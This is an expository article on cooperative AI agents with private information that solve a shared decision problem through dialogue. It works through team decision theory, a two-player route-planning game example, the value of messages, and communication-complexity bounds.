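# How two AI agents with private information solve a shared problem through dialogue

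## The problem the two agents face

Two organisers of a scientific conference have to find a reviewer for each submitted paper. Each knows some of the reviewers well enough to have a fair idea of which papers they could judge, and the two groups of reviewers partly overlap. Both organisers want the best overall assignment, but neither can work it out alone, so they talk. They could tell each other everything they know, which might take hours, or one could suggest an assignment and see whether the other objects. Most pairs would do something in between.

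Researchers now put AI systems in the same position. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses what to say or do. The agents in recent experiments mostly run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose sensors pick up different things, and coding agents that each read different files because the whole code base would not fit into one model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Such agents often cannot share everything, because bandwidth, memory and context length limit what they can send and receive. A robot may also be unable to interpret readings from another robot's sensors if its own are different. Even an agent that receives all of its partner's information may fail to work out the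 right answer from it.

An agent's *private information* is what it knows about the problem that its partner does not. The *shared reward* is a single score, given to both agents, that depends on the solution they settle on. The *joint optimum* is the assignment with the highest shared reward when both organisers' knowledge is combined. An organiser's *own-view optimum* is the assignment that looks best from that organiser's private information alone. A *protocol* is the set of rules for who sends what, in what order, and when the exchange ends. A *proposal* is a message that names a full or partial solution, such as a reviewer for paper 2 and another for paper 5, for the partner to accept or reject.

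Economists call such a group a team. Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Radner places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. The conference organisers are a team, except that they make a single decision together instead of each controlling their own.

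### The formal statement

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, wrote the problem down in a form that suits conversation. It has six parts:

- a world state $W$, which stays the same for the whole conversation;
- for each agent $i$, an observation $O_i$, which shows part of $W$ and may contain errors;
- a set $\mathcal{M}$ of messages that the agents may send;
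- a set of possible decisions, each written $W'$;
- a reward function $R_\theta$, which gives every decision a score, where $\theta$ stands for the preferences behind the score;
- a cost function $C$, which puts a price on every message, in time or effort.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to send next. At turn $t$ it gives a probability to each possible message, $\pi_i(m_t \mid O_i, m_1, \ldots, m_{t-1})$, on the basis of the agent's own observation and the conversation so far. The partner's observation does not appear in the formula. Whatever an agent learns about it has to come through the messages. The pair's aim is then

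$$\max_{W',\,m}\; R_\theta(W') - \sum_t C(m_t),$$

the reward of the decision minus the total cost of the talk that led to it.

Lin and colleagues represent the world state as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and assign a number to each point and line. A decision selects part of the graph, and its reward is the sum of the numbers in that part. Both agents know how the reward is calculated and the hard constraints on a decision, but they don't know all of the numbers. In the conference problem, the points are reviewers and papers, the number on each line is how well that reviewer fits that paper, and a valid decision gives each paper exactly one reviewer and each reviewer exactly one paper.

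The simulated conference of Lin and colleagues has eight reviewers and eight papers, and so a table of 64 scores. Each agent sees each score with probability 0.4, independently of the other. On average, both agents see about 10 of the scores, exactly one agent sees about 31, and neither sees about 23. Only the scores seen by exactly one agent are private information, and the agents cannot recover the scores that neither sees by talking. The joint optimum therefore has to mean the best solution given what the two agents know between them, which can be worse than the best solution given all 64 scores. The simulation also multiplies each agent's scores by a constant that the agent does not know, so the two cannot simply compare numbers and have to say things like "much better than", as human organisers would.

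The objective subtracts a penalty for each message, so the problem is more than a matter of pooling data. Without the penalty, and if each agent could understand everything it received, the two could exchange all their information and let the one better at calculation work out the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), a theoretical study of two agents with common interests, points out that revealing everything is useful and easy to compute but can take arbitrarily more bits than the decision requires. Experiments often replace the penalty with a cap on the number of turns. A cap is cruder, because it treats all messages up to the limit alike and forbids any after it, but it also forces the agents to choose what to say.

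Protocols differ from one study to the next. Lin and colleagues let agents write freely in ordinary language and add three formal messages for proposing, accepting and rejecting a decision. Accepting a full proposal ends the conversation, while rejecting it clears the proposal and lets the conversation continue. In Shi and colleagues' protocol, two agents take turns speaking for a fixed number of rounds, and the last speaker's choice becomes the decision. When a protocol gives one agent the final decision, both agents still share the same reward, so the deciding agent gains nothing by ignoring a partner who knows better.

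### One decision, many messages

The agents exchange many messages, but they are rewarded only once, for the joint decision they make at the end. The messages transfer information without changing the state of the world. For example, the reviewers' qualifications stay the same while the organisers talk. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises these features in its own, very similar formulation, and therefore treats the task as a one-shot joint decision.

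The better-known model in this area is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act over a series of steps, each based on its own observations, and their combined actions change the state of the world and earn one common reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the common reward makes the problem cooperative and the local views make it decentralised. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots that push a box together, where communicating takes time they could have spent pushing.

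The conversation problem fits this model if messages and formal decisions count as the actions, and Lin and colleagues describe it that way. Wang and colleagues accept that this is possible but prefer the one-shot description because it keeps attention on what the agents know. Both descriptions have merit. The world does not change during the conversation, so the joint optimum does not either, and in a simulation a researcher can compute it before the agents speak and compare their choice with it afterwards. But choosing messages is a sequence of decisions, because what is worth saying at the fifth turn depends on the first four. Planning such sequences can be very hard when the agents have separate views. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm finds the best joint policy for the general model in polynomial time, even with only two agents.

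### A running example: two travellers in one house

*Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) simplifies the problem to a two-player game called Traveling Adventurers. The game is a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The researchers created the game, and agents to play it, to study how a pair builds a solution through dialogue.

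An evil wizard has locked the two players into the same house in two parallel dimensions, one "light" and one "ghost". Both see the same rooms, and a corridor joins every pair of rooms. Each corridor contains light coins, which only one player can see and collect, and ghost coins, which only the other can. To break the curse, the players must walk the same route through the house together, visiting every room once and returning to where they started. Each picks up their own coins along the way, and at the end each player receives the full combined total.

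The players communicate only by written text and can reread the whole chat at any time. Neither has a fixed role, so either may object, suggest a route, ask about a corridor or report a coin count. The game ends when both submit a route. Games between two artificial agents also end if the players have not agreed after 15 turns each.

Write $w_A(e)$ for the first player's coins in corridor $e$ and $w_B(e)$ for the second player's. The players are looking for the round trip $T$ that maximises

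$$\sum_{e \in T} \bigl( w_A(e) + w_B(e) \bigr).$$

In the formal statement's terms, the world state is the layout with both sets of coin counts, each player's observation is the layout with one set, and a decision is a round trip. Suppose the corridor from the living room to the kitchen has 6 light coins and 2 ghost coins. The corridor is worth 8 to the pair, but one player sees only the 6 light coins and the other sees only the 2 ghost coins, so it looks good to one and poor to the other. If a player knows nothing about the partner's coins and has no reason to expect more of them in one corridor than in another, its best choice is the trip with the most coins that it can see. That trip is its own-view optimum. The two players' own-view optima can differ from each other and from the joint optimum.

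People learn the game on a board of four rooms, which has six corridors and only three different round trips, since a trip and its reverse collect the same coins. The real games have six rooms, which makes 15 corridors and 60 round trips, so each player starts with 15 of the 30 numbers that determine the answer. A computer with all 30 could check every trip in an instant, but people could not. Jeknić and colleagues chose the puzzle partly because they wanted a problem hard enough that human players would have to put the solution together step by step, even if they knew what their partner knew.

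In the game, unlike the conference, at least one player can see each coin count. If the players exchange all their numbers, nothing remains uncertain, so any shortfall comes from what they failed to say, understand or calculate.

### Neighbouring problems

Jeknić and colleagues call the dialogue between their players "negotiation", which can mislead because the parties in real bargaining want different things. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who will pay at most $b$ and a seller who will accept at least $s$, each of whom keeps that limit private. If they agree on a price $p$ between the two limits, the buyer gains $b - p$ and the seller gains $p - s$. The total gain, $b - s$, does not depend on the price, so raising the price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Both benefit from a deal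 when one is possible, but a buyer who reveals $b$ gives the seller reason to demand a price just below it. In a tournament of 15,000 such negotiations between language models, the most successful model opened with extreme demands and then made measured concessions. When the two adventurers disagree about a route, however, they disagree about facts. Each has every reason to tell the truth, because exaggerating its coin counts would only lead them both down worse corridors.

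Debate between AI agents also looks similar, with several agents exchanging messages until they reach an answer. In the usual form, however, all of them receive the same question and material. Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and often a vote decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much the exchange improves accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, a single small language model averaged 72% correct. Five copies of it averaged 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with a majority vote and no debate. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of debate, that an agent's expected belief in the right answer does not change from round to round.

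That result gives little reason to expect the same of agents with private information. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a peer's answer is another draw from much the same source, so the agent might have produced it itself on another try. But an adventurer could not discover its partner's coin counts by thinking longer. A vote would not help either, because it could only choose between trips that each player had picked with half the numbers missing.

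The last neighbour is the division of labour, in which a designer splits among several agents a task that one agent could do alone. Whether this pays depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations and found changes in performance from a gain of 80.8% on financial reasoning to a loss of 70.0% on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a general reason for scepticism. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team makes out of $C$. Write $I(Y;C)$ for the amount of information that $C$ carries about $Y$. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

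$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. When Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and teams of agents the same reasoning budget, the single agent matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts, except at the smallest budget.

When information is private, the same mathematics shows that communication can help, because neither agent has $C$. Agent $A$ starts with only its own observation $O_A$. A message $M$ from its partner raises its information about $Y$ from $I(Y; O_A)$ to $I(Y; O_A, M)$ if the message reveals something relevant that $A$ did not know, and never lowers it. An imaginary agent that held both observations would have at least as much information as the pair can exchange, so it is a natural standard of comparison, but the problem includes no such agent. In practice, the line between having private information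 and choosing to divide the work is less sharp. The coding agents that read different files have private information only because the code base is too large for one of them. If a model with a longer context window could read all the files, the question might again be whether to divide the work at all.

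## Why each agent's own best answer can miss the joint optimum

The travellers' problem is small enough to solve by hand with four rooms. The rooms are a living room (L), a kitchen (K), a bathroom (B) and an attic (A), as in the tutorial that Jeknić and colleagues gave their human players. The coin counts are invented to make the difficulty easy to see.

| Corridor | Player 1's coins | Player 2's coins | Together |
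|---|---|---|---|
| L–K | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| L–B | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| L–A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| K–B | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| K–A | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| B–A | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A round trip uses four of the six corridors. The trip L-K-B-A, for instance, ends by returning from the attic to the living room, so player 1 collects 2 + 7 + 3 + 8 = 20 coins and player 2 collects 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8.

| Round trip | Player 1 | Player 2 | Together |
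|---|---|---|---|
| L-K-B-A | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| L-K-A-B | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| L-B-K-A | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Going by their own views alone, player 1 would choose L-K-B-A and player 2 would choose L-K-A-B. Each trip is worth 28 to the pair, less than the 30.7 they would average by picking a trip at random. The joint optimum is L-B-K-A, which neither player ranks first.

The trips differ in which two corridors they leave out. Player 1's favourite, L-K-B-A, skips L–B and K–A, which together hold only 3 of player 1's coins but 15 of player 2's. Player 2's favourite skips two corridors that hold only 3 of player 2's coins but 15 of player 1's. The joint optimum skips L–K and B–A, which together hold 5 of each player's coins. Switching from either player's favourite to the joint optimum therefore loses that player 2 coins and gains the other player 10.

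Player 1 could not have worked this out alone, because its board would have looked the same if player 2's coins had matched its own. In that case, L-K-B-A would have been the best trip, with 40 coins. Deferring to the partner doesn't help either, because it only replaces one 28-coin trip with the other. Jeknić and colleagues saw their simplest language-model agent often make this mistake, suggesting what was best for its partner rather than for the pair.

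### Informing and coordinating

The players need talk for two purposes: to learn what the other knows, and to make sure that they submit the same trip.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example of a problem that agents can solve just by informing each other. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the order was correct, but the answer is obvious once they combine the two facts.

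In a stag hunt, players need to coordinate but have no private information to share. In the version in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, and everyone knows the payoffs. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. The players have separate scores, but they all do best when everyone hunts the stag. Hunting the stag makes sense only if the others will do it too, and each player may broadcast a single word before choosing. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) cites a finding that a one-word channel raised cooperation in a stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

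The travellers have to do both if different submissions score zero, which is a natural reading of the rule that they must walk together. When Jeknić and colleagues paired their agents with people, they counted a game as completed only if both players had selected the same route. Under that reading, two players who each submitted their favourite route on the four-room board without talking would score zero.

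Agents can also agree on an answer that isn't the joint optimum. When each version of Jeknić and colleagues' agent played with a copy of itself, the two submitted identical routes in 98% to 100% of games, depending on the version. But the best version found the joint optimum in only 45% of games, and the worst in 17%.

### Person-by-person and team optimality

Suppose the two players have agreed on L-K-B-A, and player 1 then realises that L-B-K-A is better. If player 1 submits the better trip and player 2 keeps to the agreement, they score 0 instead of 28. The same happens if only player 2 switches. The agreed pair of choices is *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that neither agent can raise the score by changing only its own choice. This holds even if both players know all 12 coin counts.

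How confident would player 1 have to be to switch without a word? Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 switches to L-B-K-A as well, and suppose that player 2 otherwise stays with L-K-B-A. Switching earns $36p$ on average and staying earns $28(1-p)$, so switching is better only if

$$p > \frac{28}{64} \approx 0.44.$$

If one agent said "let's take L-B-K-A instead" and the other replied "yes", $p$ would rise to nearly 1. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) describes a harsher version, the coordinated attack problem, in which the joint action brings the highest reward in one state of the world and a poor one in the other, while a safe action always brings the same reward. Even a player who learns that the state is favourable should choose the joint action only if they expect their partner to choose it too.

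Team decision theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, provides the standard that person-by-person optimality falls short of. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented teams as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first. The theory evaluates rules instead of single choices. Let $g_1$ be agent 1's rule, which turns its observation $O_1$ into a choice, and let $g_2$ be the same for agent 2. The value of a pair of rules is the average reward over all the worlds that might occur,

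$$J(g_1,g_2)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\bigl(g_1(O_1),\,g_2(O_2);\,W\bigr)\bigr].$$

A pair $(g_1^*,g_2^*)$ is *team-optimal* if no other pair does better:

$$J(g_1^*,g_2^*)\ge J(g_1,g_2)\quad\text{for all } g_1 \text{ and } g_2.$$

It is person-by-person optimal if it passes the weaker test of one change at a time:

$$J(g_1^*,g_2^*)\ge J(g_1,g_2^*)\ \text{ for all } g_1,\qquad J(g_1^*,g_2^*)\ge J(g_1^*,g_2)\ \text{ for all } g_2.$$

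The weaker condition is a Nash equilibrium, as *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) points out. Every team-optimal pair satisfies it, because a pair that beats all others also beats those that differ in one rule. But a pair can satisfy it without being team-optimal, as *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) notes. This matters in practice because a common way to look for a good pair is to hold one agent's rule fixed, improve the other's, and alternate until neither can be improved. If the travellers start from L-K-B-A, this search stops at once, 8 coins short of the optimum.

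*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2014) recalls Radner's 1962 theorem, which covers a class of problems without this trap. In these problems, nothing an agent does affects what another observes, and the cost is a smooth, strictly convex function of the actions. The person-by-person optimum is then unique and is also the team optimum. Such a cost is shaped like a bowl. Where neither agent can lower the cost by changing only its own action, the surface is flat, which happens only at the bottom.

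Smoothness is essential here. Suppose two people lift a table, one at each end, and the reward is the height of the lower end. This reward is not smooth where the ends are level. If both ends are at 30 centimetres, neither person can raise the reward alone, though together they could raise it to a metre. The travellers' choice between three separate trips is not smooth either, because there is no way to move gradually from one trip to another.

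Even without a trap, an agent can go wrong by estimating the ideal joint action and then carrying out its own part. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, show that these separate best estimates generally do not minimise the team's cost when the agents' actions interact. A small case of their shared-resource model makes the reason clear. Two agents draw amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a common resource, and agent $i$ alone knows its need $\theta_i$. The shared cost is

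$$\tfrac12 x_1^2+\tfrac12 x_2^2-\theta_1x_1-\theta_2x_2+\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2,$$

where the last term penalises heavy total use. The needs are independent, have the same spread and average zero, since all amounts are measured from their usual level. If both needs were known, agent 1 should take $(2\theta_1-\theta_2)/3$. Agent 1 doesn't know $\theta_2$, so its best estimate of that amount is $\tfrac23\theta_1$. Yet the best rule without communication is to take only $\tfrac12\theta_1$.

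The estimate is too high because the full-information solution relies on agent 2 taking less when agent 1's need is high, but agent 2 cannot see that need and so cannot adjust to it. The best rules without communication achieve three quarters of the saving possible with full information, while separate estimates achieve two thirds. The cost function is smooth and strictly convex, so Radner's theorem applies, but the separate estimates are not even person-by-person optimal.

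A team optimum also depends on what the agents can tell each other. In *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026) analyse a game from quantum physics in which two players each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and reply with a bit. If both received 1, they win by giving different replies. Otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. Two players who always reply 0 win 75% of the time, which is the team optimum for players who cannot talk and have no quantum resources. But if one player could tell the other its bit, and both knew the rule for that player's reply, they could win every time.

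### What talk is worth

An even simpler problem lets us calculate the value of talking. Two agents must choose between two options. Each option is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, with equal probability and independently of the other values, and each agent sees only its own two values. The shared reward is the sum of both agents' values for the option they choose, or zero if they choose different options.

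Without talking, the two agents can earn an average of 1.00 together by agreeing beforehand always to choose option 1, which is worth ½ on average to each of them. This agreement makes no use of what either agent sees. But if one agent broke it whenever option 1 was worth 0 to it and option 2 was worth 1, their choices would fail to match a quarter of the time, and their combined average would fall to 0.875. Checking every possible rule confirms that no silent pair can earn more than the agreement does.

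**One announcement gives an average total of 1.25.** Now one agent names its favourite and the other follows. Both options are worth 0 to the announcer a quarter of the time, so its favourite is worth 1 with probability ¾. The announcement depends only on the announcer's values, so the chosen option is still worth ½ on average to the partner. The average total is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

**Full exchange earns 1.375.** Once the agents have shared all four values, they can pick the option with the higher total. An option's total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The better total is 0 only if both are 0, which has probability 1/16. It is at most 1 if neither is 2, which has probability (¾)² = 9/16, so it is exactly 1 with probability 8/16 and is 2 with probability 7/16. The average is

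$$0\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}+1\cdot\tfrac{8}{16}+2\cdot\tfrac{7}{16}=\tfrac{22}{16}=1.375.$$

Two thirds of the possible gain therefore comes from a single announcement that reveals nothing about the partner's values. Much of the announcement's benefit is coordination. If the rules had let one agent decide for both, that agent could have earned 1.25 without saying anything, and full exchange would have added only 0.125.

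The pair can also gain the last 0.125 without exchanging all their values. The partner can overrule the announcement when the named option is worth 0 to it and the other is worth 1. If the announcer had a real preference, overruling replaces one agent's point with the other's and leaves the total unchanged. If the announcer was indifferent, the pair gains a point. The pair therefore reaches the full 1.375 with two one-bit messages, whereas exchanging all the values takes four bits. Larger problems can require far more communication, as lower bounds in communication complexity show.

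These figures are averages. On average, extra information cannot hurt agents who use it optimally, because they could always ignore it, as Moeller and Krishnamachari note, but a single true message can still do harm. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on a larger problem of the same kind, in which a team must find the option with the highest total rating. Each option has ratings of −1, 0 or +1 on several attributes, and each agent sees some of the ratings. If the best option has one poor rating and an agent shares it before the good ones, its partners will think that option less likely to be best. The training scheme therefore never gives a negative information reward to a statement that the speaker's own information supports.

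Yao and colleagues measured how much talking helps language models coordinate. Two models buy resources from a common stock for private projects, and if together they try to buy more of a resource than is available, both get nothing for that round. Each can send up to five messages before the purchases, or none in the silent condition. The models have separate rewards, so in many of the games they were partly bargaining. The closest match to a shared reward is the condition in which both can have their private best outcome at once. There, silent pairs reached the joint optimum in 39.7% of rounds and talking pairs in 70.2%. Talking could help even though neither model had to give anything up, because a model could have several equally good purchases, some of which clashed with its partner's.

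### When talk adds nothing

When one agent's view settles the answer and that agent makes the decision, its partner has nothing useful to add. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its experiments the extreme case, where one agent receives the whole problem and the pair can ignore the other agent and lose nothing. An incomplete view can also settle the answer. Suppose player 2's corridors on the four-room board could hold only 1 to 3 coins each. For any two trips, each uses two corridors that the other doesn't, so player 2's coins could favour one trip over another by at most 6 − 2 = 4. If player 1's favourite led by 5, it would be the joint optimum whatever player 2 had. Player 1 would still have to tell player 2 which trip it was if both had to submit one.

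Talk is also unnecessary when both agents have the same favourite. An option that is best for each is best for the sum, and if each has only one favourite, they will both choose it without talking. The experiment by Yao and colleagues shows why each must have only one. But the agents can't see from their own views that their favourites coincide. A silent rule of "submit your favourite" works perfectly on such boards but scores zero on the board above, so a short message to check may be worthwhile even when it changes nothing.

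### A guarantee of one half

Suppose each agent can tell the other only which option is its favourite and how much that option is worth to it, and the pair adopts the favourite with the higher stated value. If no option has a negative value for either agent, the pair always gets at least half the value of the joint optimum.

Let $v_1(x)$ and $v_2(x)$ be the values of option $x$ to the two agents, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the values of their favourites, and let $x^*$ be the joint optimum. Then

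$$v_1(x^*)+v_2(x^*)\;\le\; m_1+m_2\;\le\; 2\max(m_1,m_2).$$

The adopted option is worth $\max(m_1,m_2)$ to one agent and at least 0 to the other, so its total is at least half of the left-hand side.

This protocol cannot guarantee a better fraction. If three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.99, 0.99) to the two agents, the pair adopts one of the first two and gets a total of 1, while the third would have given them 1.98. The guarantee fails if values can be negative. If one option is worth 5 to agent 1 and −5 to agent 2, and another is worth 4 to each, the protocol picks the first, for a total of 0 instead of 8.

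The agents must also be able to compare their values, which they cannot do in the simulated conference because the multipliers are unknown. They can avoid the comparison by tossing a coin to choose between their two favourites. The joint value of each favourite is at least the value its owner assigns to it, so the joint value from the coin toss is on average at least $\tfrac12(m_1+m_2)$, which is again at least half of the joint optimum.

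On the four-room board, the two favourites tie at 20, so the players know that either one will bring at least 20 coins. They get 28, which is still less than a random trip collects on average. Every corridor on this board belongs to two of the three trips, so a random trip collects on average two thirds of all the coins, and therefore at least two thirds of the joint optimum. With six rooms, a trip uses only 6 of the 15 corridors, so a random trip guarantees on average no more than two fifths of the optimum, and exchanging favourites gives the better guarantee.

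## How much information has to be exchanged

On the four-room board, player 2 could tell player 1 all six of its corridor counts, or add them up and send three trip totals: 8, 20 and 18. Player 1 would add its own totals, get 28, 28 and 36, and know that L-B-K-A is best. Player 1 needs only the differences between trips, so player 2 could send two numbers instead of three. By player 2's counts, L-K-A-B beats L-K-B-A by 12 and L-B-K-A beats L-K-B-A by 10.

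Each of these is a *sufficient message*, meaning that the partner can make the joint decision as well with it as with the sender's full information, whatever the partner knows. The name of player 2's favourite trip is not sufficient, even with its total of 20, because player 1 still couldn't tell whether L-B-K-A holds 18 of player 2's coins or almost none.

With six rooms there are 60 trips but only 15 corridors, so a player can send a shorter list by giving the coin count for each corridor instead of the total for each trip. The list can be shortened further because every trip enters and leaves each room once. Adding one coin to each of the five corridors at the kitchen, for example, would add 2 to every trip and leave the ranking unchanged. A player can therefore subtract a fixed amount from all the corridors at a room, choosing a separate amount for each of the six rooms. If the player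 splits the rooms into two groups of three, these amounts can be chosen to reduce all six corridors inside the groups to zero. The adjusted values for the nine corridors between the groups are then enough to send.

The nine adjusted numbers can take more bits to send than the 15 counts. If each corridor holds 0 to 9 coins, the 15 counts take about 50 bits. The nine adjusted numbers spread over a wider range and take about 56 bits if the player encodes each one separately. With 0 to 99 coins per corridor, the nine numbers take about 87 bits and the 15 counts about 100.

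A sufficient message has to work for anything the partner might know, but a conversation only has to settle the actual case. In the earlier problem with two options, the pair reached the best average with two one-bit messages, even though the announcer never said whether it had a real preference. Finding the least information a pair must exchange requires counting the bits in the whole conversation.

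### Communication complexity

The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced this kind of counting in 1979. One party holds an input $x$, the other holds $y$, and they want the value of a function $f(x,y)$ that both know how to calculate. The cost of a protocol is the number of bits it uses on the worst pair of inputs. The *communication complexity* of $f$ is the cost of the best protocol:

$$D(f)=\min_{\text{protocols}}\ \max_{x,\,y}\ (\text{bits sent}).$$

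Communication complexity counts only the bits exchanged, not the computation each party does. If each input is $n$ bits long, the complexity is at most $n+1$, because one party can send its whole input and the other can reply with the answer. Some questions need far fewer bits. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of whether the two inputs together contain an odd or even number of 1s. One party can send a single bit indicating whether its own input has an odd or even number of 1s, and the other can then work out the answer.

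The standard hard question is *set disjointness*. Each party holds a subset of the same $N$ items, and they want to know whether the subsets share an item. Two agents can answer this question by making a very simple joint decision and then exchanging two more bits. Suppose they must find which of $N$ unrelated options has the highest total value, where each option is worth 0 or 1 to each agent. The highest total is 2 if some option is worth 1 to both, and at most 1 otherwise. Once the agents have found the best option, each can send one bit to say whether that option is worth 1 to it. They then know whether the sets of options they like overlap.

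Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010), in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, give a short proof that disjointness takes $N+1$ bits. Consider the $2^N$ cases in which every option is worth 1 to exactly one agent, so that the two sets never overlap. Suppose two of these cases led to the same conversation:

- in one, agent 1 likes option 1 and agent 2 likes options 2 and 3;
- in the other, agent 1 likes options 1 and 2 and agent 2 likes option 3.

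Now suppose agent 1 has its set from the second case and agent 2 has its set from the first. The conversation would again be the same, because each agent's messages depend only on its own set and what it has heard. The agents would again conclude that their sets don't overlap, but both now like option 2. Each of the $2^N$ cases therefore needs its own conversation, and overlapping sets need at least one more, which is more conversations than $N$ bits can distinguish.

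Finding the best option therefore takes at least $N-1$ bits in the worst case, however many turns the agents take. One agent could send its whole list in $N$ bits and let the other name the best option in about $\log_2 N$ more, so a cleverer conversation can save very little. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi present a proof that the number of bits needed stays proportional to $N$ even if the agents can toss coins and may be wrong in a small fixed share of cases.

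The same argument limits approximate solutions. In the previous section, two agents who exchanged only their favourites and the values of those favourites always got at least half of the joint optimum. For unrelated options, no protocol that uses little communication can guarantee more than half. If the best total is 2, any total above half of it must also be 2, so a protocol that guaranteed more than half would have to find the option that both agents like. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* uses this gap between 1 and 2 to show that a program with little memory cannot even estimate how often the most common item appears in a long stream of data.

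These are worst cases, and typical cases can be very different. Suppose there are 1,000 options and each agent likes each one with probability ½, independently. One agent can name options it likes until its partner agrees to one, which takes two attempts on average, or about 22 bits. More generally, if the sets of options the two agents like are independent, roughly $\sqrt{N}\log N$ bits are enough for a small error rate, as Chattopadhyay and Pitassi report. In the cases behind the bound proportional to $N$, the sets are not independent, and each agent likes about a quarter of the options but shares at most one with its partner.

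Taking turns greatly reduces the communication needed for the *index problem*, though not for disjointness. In the index problem, one agent holds a table of $K$ bits and the other needs one particular entry. If only the table holder may speak, it must send $K$ bits to be certain of success. With fewer, two tables would produce the same message, and the partner would get a wrong answer for one of them whenever it needed an entry on which they differ. If the partner can first say which entry it needs, the total falls to $\lceil\log_2 K\rceil+1$ bits. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

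### Problems with helpful structure

The options in the hard case are unrelated, so an agent that learns about one learns nothing about the rest. In many real problems, though, one fact rules out many solutions at once.

Blikstad, van den Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching*, studied a matching problem in which two parties each hold part of the information. Suppose two organisers want to match as many of $n$ papers as possible with $n$ reviewers, each of whom can take one paper. Only some reviewer–paper pairs are acceptable, and each acceptable pair is known to exactly one organiser. There may be up to $n^2$ acceptable pairs, but the organisers can find the best matching by exchanging at most a constant times $n\log^2 n$ bits.

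The method works through prices. Imagine a price on every reviewer and every paper such that the two prices in each acceptable pair add up to at least 1. Then no assignment can match more papers than the sum of all the prices, because each match uses up at least 1 of that sum and nobody is matched twice. The organisers search for a price list with a low sum:

1. Both calculate the same trial price list, at the centre of all the lists still possible.
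2. Each looks through its own acceptable pairs for one whose prices add up to less than 1.
3. If either finds one, it names that pair, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits.
4. Both discard every price list that fails for that pair, and calculate a new centre.

Each named pair eliminates a fixed share of the remaining lists. After about $n$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the organisers have either found a valid list or shown that none exists for the sum they were trying, without having to list all their pairs. This reduction depends on back-and-forth conversation. If only one organiser may speak, they again need about $n^2$ bits, and Blikstad and colleagues note that with only a handful of turns they still need well over $n$ bits.

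*On the Communication Complexity of Maximum Matching and Negative-Weight Shortest Paths* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists how many bits the best known protocols exchange for many problems in which two parties each know some of the lines in a graph of $n$ points. Finding the shortest routes from one point to all others takes roughly $n$ bits, again ignoring logarithms. Matching when anyone may be paired with anyone, as with room-mates, takes about $n^{3/2}$ bits with the best known protocols.

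All of this assumes one organiser or the other can check each pair alone. If a pair is acceptable only when both organisers approve it, the problem contains disjointness, and Blikstad and colleagues show that the communication required is again about $n^2$. The same is true if each organiser privately scores every pair 0 or 1 and the two scores are added, because an assignment in which every pair scores 2 uses only pairs that both approve.

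The travellers are in this harder position because each corridor's value is the sum of two private counts. For example, suppose a house has a hall and two wings of 50 rooms each. Every corridor inside a wing or leading to the hall has one coin for each traveller. A corridor between the wings has 0 or 1 coins for each traveller, and only that traveller knows which. A round trip passes through the hall only once, so it must also use at least one corridor between the wings. It can collect the maximum of 202 coins only if some corridor between the wings has a coin for each traveller. If there is such a corridor, the travellers can build a 202-coin trip that uses it.

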